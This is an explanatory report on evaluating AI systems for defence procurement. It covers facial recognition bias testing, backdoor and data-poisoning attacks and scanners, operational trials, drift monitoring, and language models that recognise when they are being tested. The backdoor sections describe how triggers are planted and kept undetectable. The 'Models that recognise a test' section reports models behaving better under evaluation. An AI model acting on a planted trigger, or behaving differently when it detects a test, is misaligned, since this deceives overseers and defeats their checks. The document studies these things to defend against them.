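Police chiefs learned of the bias in the Cognitec software in September 2024, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to DESIblitz, the police lead for the database said the reversal was meant to protect the public from dangerous people and that reissued training would guard against the bias.

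The fall to 14% doesn't show how many genuine leads the police lost. Many of the missing matches may have been false, but real matches may also have been lost, because searches often use stills from security cameras or doorbells, while NPL's test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the range of scores, so a threshold that misses 3% of people in the test could miss many more in practice. To estimate how many of the missing matches were real, police would have needed to follow up a sample of searches at both settings and record which matches were correct.

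Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, but the Home Office did not publish the results until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only the week before publication, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

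The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec results says that the department had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the new algorithm, from Idemia, made no errors at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. The result is excellent, but the test used photographs of the same 401 volunteers, so as many as 0.7% of people could still be hard for the algorithm to recognise. The test also provides little evidence of how well the algorithm works on blurred stills.

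The Home Office also relies on people to catch false matches. A trained operator and then an investigator must check each possible match and look for other evidence. NPL's tests did not include this human check, which has had less testing than the algorithm. In November 2026 inspectors found that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting, according to a Guardian report recounted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

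NPL could measure the bias, but it had no power to make police keep the higher threshold. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body that could enforce standards.

### What a pass covers

Corsight AI (2026) announced the March results under a headline describing its product as validated as reliable and equitable. The results support that claim only for Apollo 4 at a threshold of 55 or above, with a watchlist of 18,000, on sunny days and for people like the volunteers. The software failed at a threshold of 50.

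Test results for one version of a product may not apply to another, because developers keep changing their software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 of the Cognitec software, which was released in 2020, although the current version was 5.9. The police could have learned little about their version from a good NIST score for the newer one. Similarly, Idemia's 2026 NIST results may not apply to the version that NPL tested in 2025.

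The mix of people police search for also affects who is wrongly named. NPL calculated that, at a Cognitec threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of top false matches if police searched for equal numbers from each group, but 9% if the searches followed arrest figures. A police contract should therefore name the version, threshold, database size and expected population, and require a new test when any of them changes materially.

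### Could the same scheme work for target recognition?

Face recognition suits independent testing partly because the task is narrow. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and that definition stays the same from year to year. Finding vehicles in drone images is harder to define. Testers have to decide whether a lorry under a tree counts if only its bonnet is visible, and the list of vehicles changes as opponents buy new ones. A laboratory could still test a limited task, such as finding unobscured lorries of ten named types from a stated height.

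The error measures also need more work. A face search can be scored on whether it returns a false match, but a single drone image can contain any number of false alarms. Testers would have to agree how closely a box must fit a vehicle to count as a detection, and whether to count false alarms per image, per hour or per square kilometre. A defence ministry could settle these questions with its suppliers before a tender.

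NIST's method already depends on suppliers never seeing the test images, so a laboratory with security clearance could run a supplier's software on classified footage and release only the scores. The laboratory would need to limit the detail, because a table showing which vehicles the detector misses would be valuable to an opponent. With less detail, the supplier would find it harder to fix the faults.

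A shortage of images is a bigger problem. Police routinely take custody photographs, so NPL had 180,000 of them to use. No ministry has a comparable supply of footage showing an opponent's vehicles in snow, filmed with the camera it plans to buy. Allies could pool their footage, though each would have to trust the others with it.

The comparison with target recognition is weakest on repeatability. NPL could test four suppliers' products on images from 2022 because people's faces hadn't changed in response to the first test. Opponents change their camouflage once they learn what a detector can pick up, so a score on old footage may then be a poor measure of current performance. Spoof testing has the same difficulty, since a laboratory can try only the masks its staff have thought of. A target recognition laboratory could keep one fixed set of images for comparing products and add a second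 set each year, with new camouflage chosen by a red team that has studied the latest detectors.

The laboratory would also need independence from the buyer. NPL had no stake in Cognitec's sales, but the Home Office commissioned the tests, owned the contract for the software and published the results more than a year after police chiefs knew of the bias. A classified result might never be published. The ministry could require the laboratory to send its full results, including any threshold at which the detector failed, to the programme office and to an official outside the programme at the same time.

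## Inspecting data and models for tampering

A vehicle detector can do well in weather, attack and laboratory tests and still contain a backdoor. Somebody who tampers with it during development could teach it to ignore any lorry with a particular mark on the roof. It would then work normally until the opponent painted that mark on its lorries. To find a backdoor, the ministry usually has to inspect the model, its training data and the records of where both came from.

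### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a square of 16 tiles, each in one of four colours. There are about 4.3 billion such squares, so a tester who tried a million at random would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the right one. The odds are somewhat better in practice because models often respond to near copies of a trigger.

Triggers can also look ordinary. IARPA (2024), the research agency of the US intelligence services, warns that a trigger may be a natural object present only when the adversary wants to manipulate the system. It gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. For language models, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes triggers such as the current year in the model's instructions. A model with such a trigger can pass a standard safety evaluation one year and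 misbehave the next.

### Where tampering can happen

An attacker can poison the training data. NIST gives the example of adding a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The attacker may not need access to the developer's computers, because some large datasets are lists of links to other people's websites. If the domain name of one of those sites lapses, anyone can buy it and change the images.

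An attacker can also alter pretrained models, which many developers download and adapt to save time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. If a supplier adapted that model, the supplier's own training data would still look clean. Other weak points include model files that carry malicious code, badly secured hosting services and employees with legitimate access.

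These attacks seem to be rare so far. Researchers who ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. But a military detector is a more tempting target than most public models.

Poisoning a language model takes few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

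It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned one to obey harmful requests after a trigger. They didn't test image detectors, but a contract that only limits bad data to, say, 0.1% of the total would still give little protection.

### What each inspection needs

| Inspection | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing triggers | Usually the parameters and some clean examples | Can miss complex triggers and flag clean models |
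| Classifying models by their weights | The parameters, and many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Works poorly on unfamiliar designs |
| Examining internal activity | The parameters, and the means to run the model on chosen inputs | Many methods suit only one kind of attack |
| Examining training data | All data and labels, including those behind any pretrained model | Poisoned examples can be few and look normal |
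| Checking signatures and records | Signed files, the signer's public key and the supplier's records | Cannot show that the original was clean |

Testers try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for one small pattern that hides almost any vehicle from the detector. The search resembles a white-box attack, but its purpose is to check whether the pattern is small or effective enough to suggest tampering. This is often hard to judge, because some patterns fool a clean object detector more than half the time, while a reconstructed copy of a real trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time.

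Weights are the parameters that set the strength of a network's internal connections. To classify models by their weights, researchers train many models, plant backdoors in some, and then train a second program to tell the two groups apart using statistics such as the average and largest weight in each layer. Checking a new model is usually quick, but the ministry would first need a set of models with and without backdoors. One TrojAI round on object detectors supplied 121 such models.

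If the supplier started from a known public model, inspectors can compare the two and study only the changes. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection much easier, so it is worth asking for the name and exact version of the original.

Reading all the data in a large training set is rarely practical. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model in the poisoning experiment learned from roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. The reviewer might not recognise a poisoned document, since researchers have poisoned image collections without making any single example look suspicious. Reviewers can use their time better by checking data from untrusted sources and looking for clusters of odd labels.

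### What TrojAI found

IARPA's TrojAI programme started work in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Research teams built backdoor detectors, and NIST ran them on models withheld from the teams, some clean and some backdoored. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

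The table shows the best scores that Reese and colleagues report for the two main approaches.

| Models inspected | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | Not reported | 1.00 |

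The object detectors matter most to the ministry. The 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, while the 2023 round was more varied. One simple weight classifier scored 0.96 in the 2022 round but only about 0.5 in the 2023 round. Trigger reconstruction did better. One such tool, ODSCAN, averaged 94% accuracy on 594 object detectors and took a few hundred seconds per model, compared with about 50 hours for older scanners.

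Scanners had mixed results on unfamiliar backdoors. Image scanners built for one round often did badly on models from another. The researchers also tested scanners on models whose triggers worked less reliably than those in the official tests. Such triggers may still be good enough for an attacker who can show them many times. For models that answer questions about a text, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, four scanners had perfect scores in the official test, but the worst of them did roughly no better than chance on 12 models with weaker triggers.

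A positive scan is also hard to interpret when backdoors are rare. Suppose one delivered model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 88% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Only about 15% of flagged models would have a backdoor. A clean scan would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800.

Some false alarms still deserve attention. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an opponent may be able to exploit these much like a planted trigger. The ministry should therefore test any pattern a scanner finds, whether or not someone planted it.

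Repairing a backdoored model is less reliable than replacing it. TrojAI's score for a repair was the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate multiplied by the share of ordinary performance the model kept. One method scored 0.94 out of 1 on image classifiers, but the best entry for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

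### Newer scanners for language models

A Microsoft scanner tries to extract poisoned examples that a model has memorised, then searches them for recurring strings that could be triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. These backdoors all produced a fixed output. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

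Inspectors may find phrases that resemble a trigger but don't activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top results included "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Even if inspectors find a working trigger, blocking it may leave others available. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful behaviour.

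A model's internal activity may help detect backdoors of kinds not seen before. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that most existing methods work poorly on unseen backdoors, but that a classifier trained on the internal features of one backdoor also recognised others, including some in different models. Such features are more useful for detecting backdoors than for removing them. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found many features that reliably responded to a trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the triggered behaviour.

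### Backdoors that no feasible inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious developer can give any model a backdoor that no feasible amount of black-box testing will reveal. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model gives its normal output unless the input contains a valid signature. To find the backdoor by querying the model, a tester would have to forge a signature, and the proof assumes that no efficient program can do this.

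An inspector with the parameters might notice the signature check. For some simple models, however, a backdoor can provably stay hidden even from somebody who has all the parameters and training data. The attacker only needs to control the random numbers used in training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) formally defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient program can tell the output of honest training from the output of the backdooring process.

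This white-box result has narrow assumptions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the proof for one type of model assumes that CLWE, roughly the problem of spotting a faint regular pattern hidden in random data, is hard to solve. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the original construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended the idea to any neural network by scrambling its code with indistinguishability obfuscation, but this is still impractical.

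The black-box proof applies to the ministry's detector, so the ministry cannot rule out a backdoor through queries alone. The original white-box proof does not apply, because the detector has many layers and probably started as a pretrained model. A signature hidden in exact pixel values would probably be lost when painted on a lorry and filmed from a drone, so a physical trigger may have to be cruder and easier to find. An opponent who could alter images on the data link could still use such a signature.

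### What a bill of materials records and proves

A bill of materials for a model is a structured list of what went into it. It typically names the model and its version, any pretrained model it came from, the datasets, the training software and the supplier of each part. CycloneDX and SPDX, two open formats for listing software components, have fields for models and datasets.

The list should also give each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one parameter changes the hash. The supplier then signs the list digitally. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the ministry knows that nobody has altered the files since the key holder signed the list.

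A match doesn't prove that the files were clean when they were signed, or that the list is complete. A supplier who unknowingly trained on poisoned images could sign an accurate bill of materials for a backdoored detector, and someone who stole the signing key could sign a false one.

The record still lets the ministry confirm that the model on the drone is the one its testers examined, which helps enforce the retesting rule in clause (d). If researchers later discover that a public dataset was poisoned, officials can use the record to quickly find every product that used that dataset. For data collected from the web, the supplier should record a hash of each image as well as its address, because the image at that address can change.

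### When the supplier will not disclose data or weights

Most of these inspections require access to the model's weights. TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that the researchers assumed they would have this access. Commercial suppliers may refuse it, often to protect trade secrets.

The ministry can then ask for the model to be inspected at the supplier's site. The supplier runs an agreed scanner on its own computers while an independent assessor watches, and only the results leave the site. The assessor should check that the scanned file has the same hash as the delivered one. The assessor should also try the scanner on a model with a known backdoor, just as an attack test should be tried on a model with a known fault.

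If the supplier refuses this too, the buyer can still do some scanning by querying the model. BAIT, a scanner from the TrojAI programme, looks for a sentence that a language model has learned to produce as a fixed response. It tries each possible first word and checks whether the rest follows with unusual certainty. Its developers tested it on 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models, and report an average AUC of 0.98. BAIT would not help with a vehicle detector, and a clean result would not rule out the signature backdoors described above.

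The supplier may be more willing to disclose a signed bill of materials than the data. The contract can require one, along with prompt notice of any compromised component and a right to inspect the model after an incident. The ministry can also run a second detector from another supplier and investigate when the two disagree. This works only if the detectors don't share a pretrained model or dataset, which the ministry can check by comparing their bills of materials. If one hidden trigger could lead to deaths and no such safeguard is available, the ministry should buy a product it can inspect.

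## Operational trials and monitoring in service

An operational trial tests the system in conditions such as dust on the lens, a lost radio link, and an opposing force (a unit that plays the enemy) that hides its vehicles and jams signals. It measures whether the crew completes its mission, which a good model score doesn't guarantee. The US defence think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with operational performance.

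### Strong models in weak systems, and the reverse

Suppose the ministry's detector finds 90% of vehicles in a trial, the data link delivers 80% of those detections in time, and the operator correctly handles 85% of the ones that arrive. The crew acts on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 61% of vehicles. Improving the detector to 95% would raise this to 65%, but improving the link to 95% would raise it to 73%.

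A system can also work well with a weak model. If a detector finds only 70% of vehicles on each pass, three drone passes from different directions could show the crew about 97% of them at least once. That figure assumes that misses on different passes are independent, so testers need to check it by flying repeated passes over the same vehicles.

Testers should log when the model detects each vehicle, when the alert arrives and what the operator does, so that they know which part to fix. They should also test the operator. The US Department of Defense lists "calibrated trust" among the subjects for developmental testing. Users have calibrated trust when they rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants. To measure this, testers could insert 50 false detections into the video. If the operator accepts 20 of them, the operator is catching only 60% of false alarms.

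A trial with 30 vehicles can expose a failing link or a confusing screen, but is far too small to establish the detection rates in clause (b).

### Project Maven outside the desert

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017, uses machine learning to find objects in drone video and other imagery. The figures below come from the press rather than official test reports. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, repeats Bloomberg's comparison of the system with soldiers. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, gave more figures in an interview with The Wire China. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, gives another for Afghanistan.

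| Task or place | Reported success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers identifying a tank | 84% | York, citing Bloomberg |
| Maven identifying a tank | About 60% | York, citing Bloomberg |
| Maven identifying a tank in snow | 30% | York, citing Bloomberg |
| Maven in Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Maven in the Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Maven in Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |

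The drops are large and the accounts broadly agree, so snow and green backgrounds probably did make the models perform much worse. But the accounts all omit the number of images, the alarm threshold and whether "success" takes false alarms into account. The rows may therefore measure different things, and a buyer can't compare them with the 80% in clause (b). The soldiers' 84% may also be unreliable, because Manson says the Maven team struggled to establish a human baseline.

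In Ukraine, the models also failed to distinguish working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. The US collected new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the models, and the scores began to recover. Manson gives no final score and says the work took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

An earlier deployment in Somalia failed for a different reason. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the model examined each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the model. At 30 frames a second, even a model that finds an object in 90% of frames would miss it in three frames every second on average.

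The team then sent somebody who understood the analysts' work. That person encouraged them to try the model again and helped adjust how they used it, including whether it should mark a person with an outline or with a solid patch that might hide a weapon. The model later detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. One detection is little evidence of the model's detection rate, but the analysts could not have benefited from it while they were ignoring the system.

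### Drones and boats in trials

The Pentagon's Artemis project is meant to test long-range attack drones under electronic warfare and without satellite navigation, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025). Albon (2025), a reporter who watched a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025, wrote in *Jammed and confused* that neither of the two drones performed well under jamming. One repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. The other flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire.

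The official in charge said it was too early to tell how far jamming or software bugs were to blame. Both drones had improved by the end, but the account omits how many runs each made, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. If the companies changed their software between runs, the early and late results would also come from different systems.

Jamming trials are hard to arrange. The organiser started looking for a site the summer before, according to Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025).

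In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported from videos and unnamed sources. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Navy declined to comment. One source blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the onboard systems and separate autonomy software. If that is right, better object recognition alone would not have prevented either accident.

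The main official evidence covers weapons of all kinds, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for AI. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. Where there was enough evidence to judge, it rated 4 of 11 systems fully effective and 3 of 13 fully suitable, a measure that includes reliability, safety and training. Over the previous nine years, 53% of systems had been effective. If the underlying rate were still 53%, a result of 4 or fewer out of 11 would occur by chance about one time in five.

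The types of fault are more useful to the ministry than the totals. The office commonly found immature software, poor reliability, weak network connections and poor usability. It also found that some programmes had tested a different version from the one they fielded, or had fielded a system before any operational test.

A lack of suitable test sites is part of the problem. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more jammers, with realistic signal congestion, and for permanent test environments where several unmanned systems can operate together. According to Inside Defense, an earlier DOT&E study found no range ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically. DOT&E could not make even a preliminary assessment of one family of air-launched Army drones, because the programme was immature and had done too little operational testing.

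### Checking for drift

According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, a fielded model is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data. The ministry therefore needs to watch for drift, a gradual change in the model's inputs or performance.

Software can compare each week's images with the test images, but this doesn't measure how well the detector finds vehicles. To measure that, analysts have to label a random sample of the video, including stretches where the detector reported nothing. If they check only its alarms, they can count false alarms but not missed vehicles.

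Suppose the monitoring team checks 100 vehicles a week and raises an alarm if the detector found 84 or fewer. If the true detection rate is still 90%, there will be a false alarm in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. If the rate has fallen to 80%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is about 87%. Checking 100 vehicles a week in each of six weather conditions would produce about 12 false alarms a year and require six times as much labelling.

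Recording everything may be impossible on a small drone with a poor link. The National Academies describe how some makers of autonomous vehicles save data mainly when the software and the driver disagree. The ministry could likewise save data mainly when its detector and operators disagree. This would supply useful examples for retraining, but would make the detector look worse than it is. It would also leave out any vehicle that both missed, so the ministry would still need the random sample.

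### Using a monitor to limit silent misses

A monitor can help even if nobody knows how the detector performs in some conditions. Suppose tests show that the detector misses at most 10% of vehicles in tested conditions, and the ministry assumes the worst case for untested conditions, that it misses every vehicle. The monitor, a separate program, warns the operator whenever an image looks unfamiliar, and the operator then searches the image by eye. Tests show that the monitor fails to warn the operator about at most 10% of vehicles in unfamiliar images.

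Call a vehicle that the detector misses without any warning a silent miss. If a share u of vehicles appears in untested conditions, then:

silent misses ≤ (1 − u) × 10% + u × 10% = 10%

Without the monitor, the second term would be u × 100%, so the limit would be 14.5% if 5% of vehicles appeared in untested conditions and 55% if half did. With the monitor, the ministry can claim that the system silently misses no more than 10% of vehicles, although it still can't claim that the detector works everywhere. If each of the two test results holds at 95% confidence, the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence.

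The monitor's own error rate is the weak point, because testers can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar image they have. They might test it on images with snow and dust, but a new camouflage net could make a lorry look like an ordinary bush, and the monitor would treat the image as familiar. If the monitor actually gave no warning for 60% of the vehicles in unfamiliar images, and half of all vehicles appeared in such images, the limit would rise from 10% to 35%. The monitor and detector can also fail together if they share a dirty lens or training data, and an opponent can try to fool both.

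False warnings matter too. A monitor that checks one image a second and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images would give 1,800 false warnings in a ten-hour flight. An operator would soon ignore them. The ministry could require several flagged images in a row before a warning, but this would delay genuine warnings.

### Fallback controllers and incident records

In runtime assurance, the monitor switches control to a simpler fallback controller instead of warning a person, and it must do so early enough for the fallback to avoid the hazard. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a hill. The monitor takes two seconds to detect the problem, the switch takes one second, and the fallback needs 60 metres to turn. The drone covers 60 metres before the turn begins, so it needs 120 metres in total. If the monitor only begins to react when the hill is 100 metres away, the drone will crash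 even though every part works as designed.

Stopping isn't always safe either. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post retelling a Wall Street Journal report, describes a US Navy exercise in May 2025 with about 30 drone boats. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked overnight to tow them to shore, and the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Tests of the fallback should therefore include other traffic and many vehicles stopping at once.

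Incident records show which faults recur, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of flights or hours flown. In November 2025 an Altius drone made by the US company Anduril dived 8,000 feet into the ground during an Air Force test, and a second spiralled down soon afterwards, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The company called such failures isolated and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. If those were the only two crashes, the rate would be about one per 1,000 hours, but Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed.

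Public databases also classify events in ways that don't suit a buyer. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) treats the drone crashes as a "hazard" because they harmed nobody, but a ministry buying the drone would count them as failures. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes the boat accidents to AI malfunctions and leaves out the human error that Reuters' source described.

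The ministry can estimate how many faults are missing from its records by comparing two separate sets. Suppose operators report 40 faults, an automatic log records 30, and 20 appear in both. The operators reported two-thirds of the faults in the log, which suggests that their 40 reports are about two-thirds of all faults, or 60 in total. The two records contain 50 different faults between them, so about ten are missing. This estimate assumes that the records are independent. Silent misses would probably appear in neither, so the real number is likely to be higher.

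### What to retest after an update

An update rarely invalidates all the evidence. The table shows what the ministry would have to repeat for its detector.

| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Proofs, attack tests, weather tests, backdoor scans | Trial results for the data link and airframe |
| New camera or viewing angle | Detection rates, printed-pattern tests, drift limits | Backdoor scan of the unchanged model |
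| New onboard chip | Timing, detection scores, proofs that assume the old arithmetic | Labelled test images, records of the training data |
| New operator screen | Trials of the operator and the whole system | Tests of the model alone |
| New region | Overall detection rate, drift limits | Results for individual conditions that also occur there |
| New alarm threshold | Detection and false alarm rates, recalculated from stored scores | Backdoor scan, records of the training data |

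A sensor change can reduce accuracy as much as a poor model update. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program that was right perhaps 25% of the time on data from a second sensor, according to Fudzilla's *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021). The first sensor was used to look for one missile from an oblique angle, and the second to look for several from almost directly above. Because the angle and the number of missiles changed along with the sensor, the result doesn't show which change caused the low accuracy.

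Regression tests limit the cost of retesting by running the new version on old cases. Suppose the old detector found 920 of 1,000 vehicles and the new one finds 925. The new version found 40 vehicles that the old one had missed, but missed 35 that the old one had found. In the desert images, it gained 5 vehicles and lost 25. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The ministry should reject the update for desert use, or keep the old version there.

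Because both versions are tested on the same images, the ministry needs no new footage to find this out. It should still replace some of the images after each round, or the supplier will gradually tune the detector to the test. It also needs to add images of the conditions that prompted the update, since the National Academies advise evaluating a retrained model on both old and newly observed conditions.

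The new version can then run on live video with its detections hidden from the crew, while analysts compare it with the old one. This tests the model in current conditions at little risk, but can't show how operators will react to it. A change to the screen, or a large change in the number of alerts, requires another trial with users.

Large language models make retesting harder because suppliers replace them often. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of release. They argue that constant change makes "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, and that fluent, precise recommendations may lead operators to defer to a model too readily. Thirty days is enough time for an automated regression test but not for a field trial that needs a year's preparation. The Defense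 Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, called for testing to continue beyond the acquisition process, which would let evidence build up between major trials.

### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect; people scored 0.92. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models in these studies are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

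This could make a trial badly misleading. Suppose the ministry's language model mishandles 5% of documents in ordinary use but only 0.2% when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of the test documents, the trial will measure an error rate of 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.2%. Testing more documents would make the ministry more confident in this figure without correcting it.

Testers can make the trial harder for the model under test to recognise by using real past reports, with their spelling mistakes and irrelevant pages left in, and sending them through the normal system. They can also use another model to try to separate the test documents from live ones. The trial needs more work if that model succeeds, but even if it fails, the model under test may still detect a difference that the other one missed.

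The best check is to compare the trial with a random sample from service. With 400 documents in each, error rates of 1.2% and 5% would produce about 5 and 20 errors, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The ministry would then have to find out whether the model had detected that it was being tested or had received harder documents in service.

A trial of the vehicle detector can differ from ordinary use. Vehicles on a military range may be clean and parked in the open, and crews may concentrate harder when they know someone is scoring them. The supplier's engineers may also be on hand to restart the software. The ministry should keep the engineers out of the scored runs unless they will also be there when the system is in service.

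## Surveys and audits of how testing is done

In 2026, researchers and government auditors studied the people, tools and offices involved in running these tests and judging whether the results support the supplier's claim. Their findings are evidence of how likely a buyer is to notice when a detector falls short. The findings cannot show whether a given detector is robust, because the researchers and auditors did not test any systems themselves.

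### What practitioners want from an audit

An audit is broader than a test because it judges whether test results, such as how many vehicles a detector finds in fog, and other evidence together support the claim in the contract. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a study of what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and added a 44th after reading the comments.

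Overall, 81% of the ratings were favourable. The table shows the extremes and a few others that matter to a defence buyer.

| Requirement for an audit | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Use tools that work with the system's existing infrastructure | 88% | 4% |
| Check the quality of the test data | 88% | 5% |
| Build checks into the process for releasing and updating models | 84% | 2% |
| Use standardised measures of robustness | 83% | 11% |
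| Include an independent review | 76% | 4% |
| Address training methods meant to improve robustness | 73% | 5% |
| Involve people according to their exposure to robustness risks | 72% | 9% |

The last two had the least support. On training methods, one respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". Under the final wording, auditors are to assess whether such training worked, so that they don't improve a model and then judge their own work.

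Standardised measures drew the most outright disagreement, from 14 of the 128 respondents. In their comments, several people supported common measures and terms but opposed requiring everyone to use the same tools or methods. Similarly, a ministry can compare bidders' scores if it gives them all the same fog test, but a test designed for colour cameras would be a poor guide to how well an infrared detector performs.

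The comments and the ratings did not always match. In the comments, some respondents objected to making checks in the release process mandatory, because not every organisation has the systems to run them. But only three people disagreed with that requirement in the ratings, the fewest for any of the 43 requirements.

High agreement is weak evidence here because each item described something desirable that an audit "should" do. Respondents could endorse all 43 requirements without considering whether anyone could afford an audit that met them. Asking them to divide a fixed budget among the requirements would have revealed more about their priorities.

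The respondents were also inexperienced. The researchers invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 replied. Of the 128 whose answers they kept, about four-fifths had no more than three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third reported having done either. The literature search may also have missed technical papers, because it required terms such as "interview" or "survey". Deloitte, which sells audit services, paid for part of the research, but the researchers say it had no role in the design or analysis.

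The 44th requirement concerns parts from other companies, such as a pretrained model or a cloud service. Auditors should identify these parts, assess how a fault or change in them would affect the system, and state how any lack of access limits their conclusion. The researchers added this requirement after two respondents pointed out that it was missing, so nobody has rated it. The ministry's detector probably started as someone else's model, which makes this requirement one of the most relevant to the ministry.

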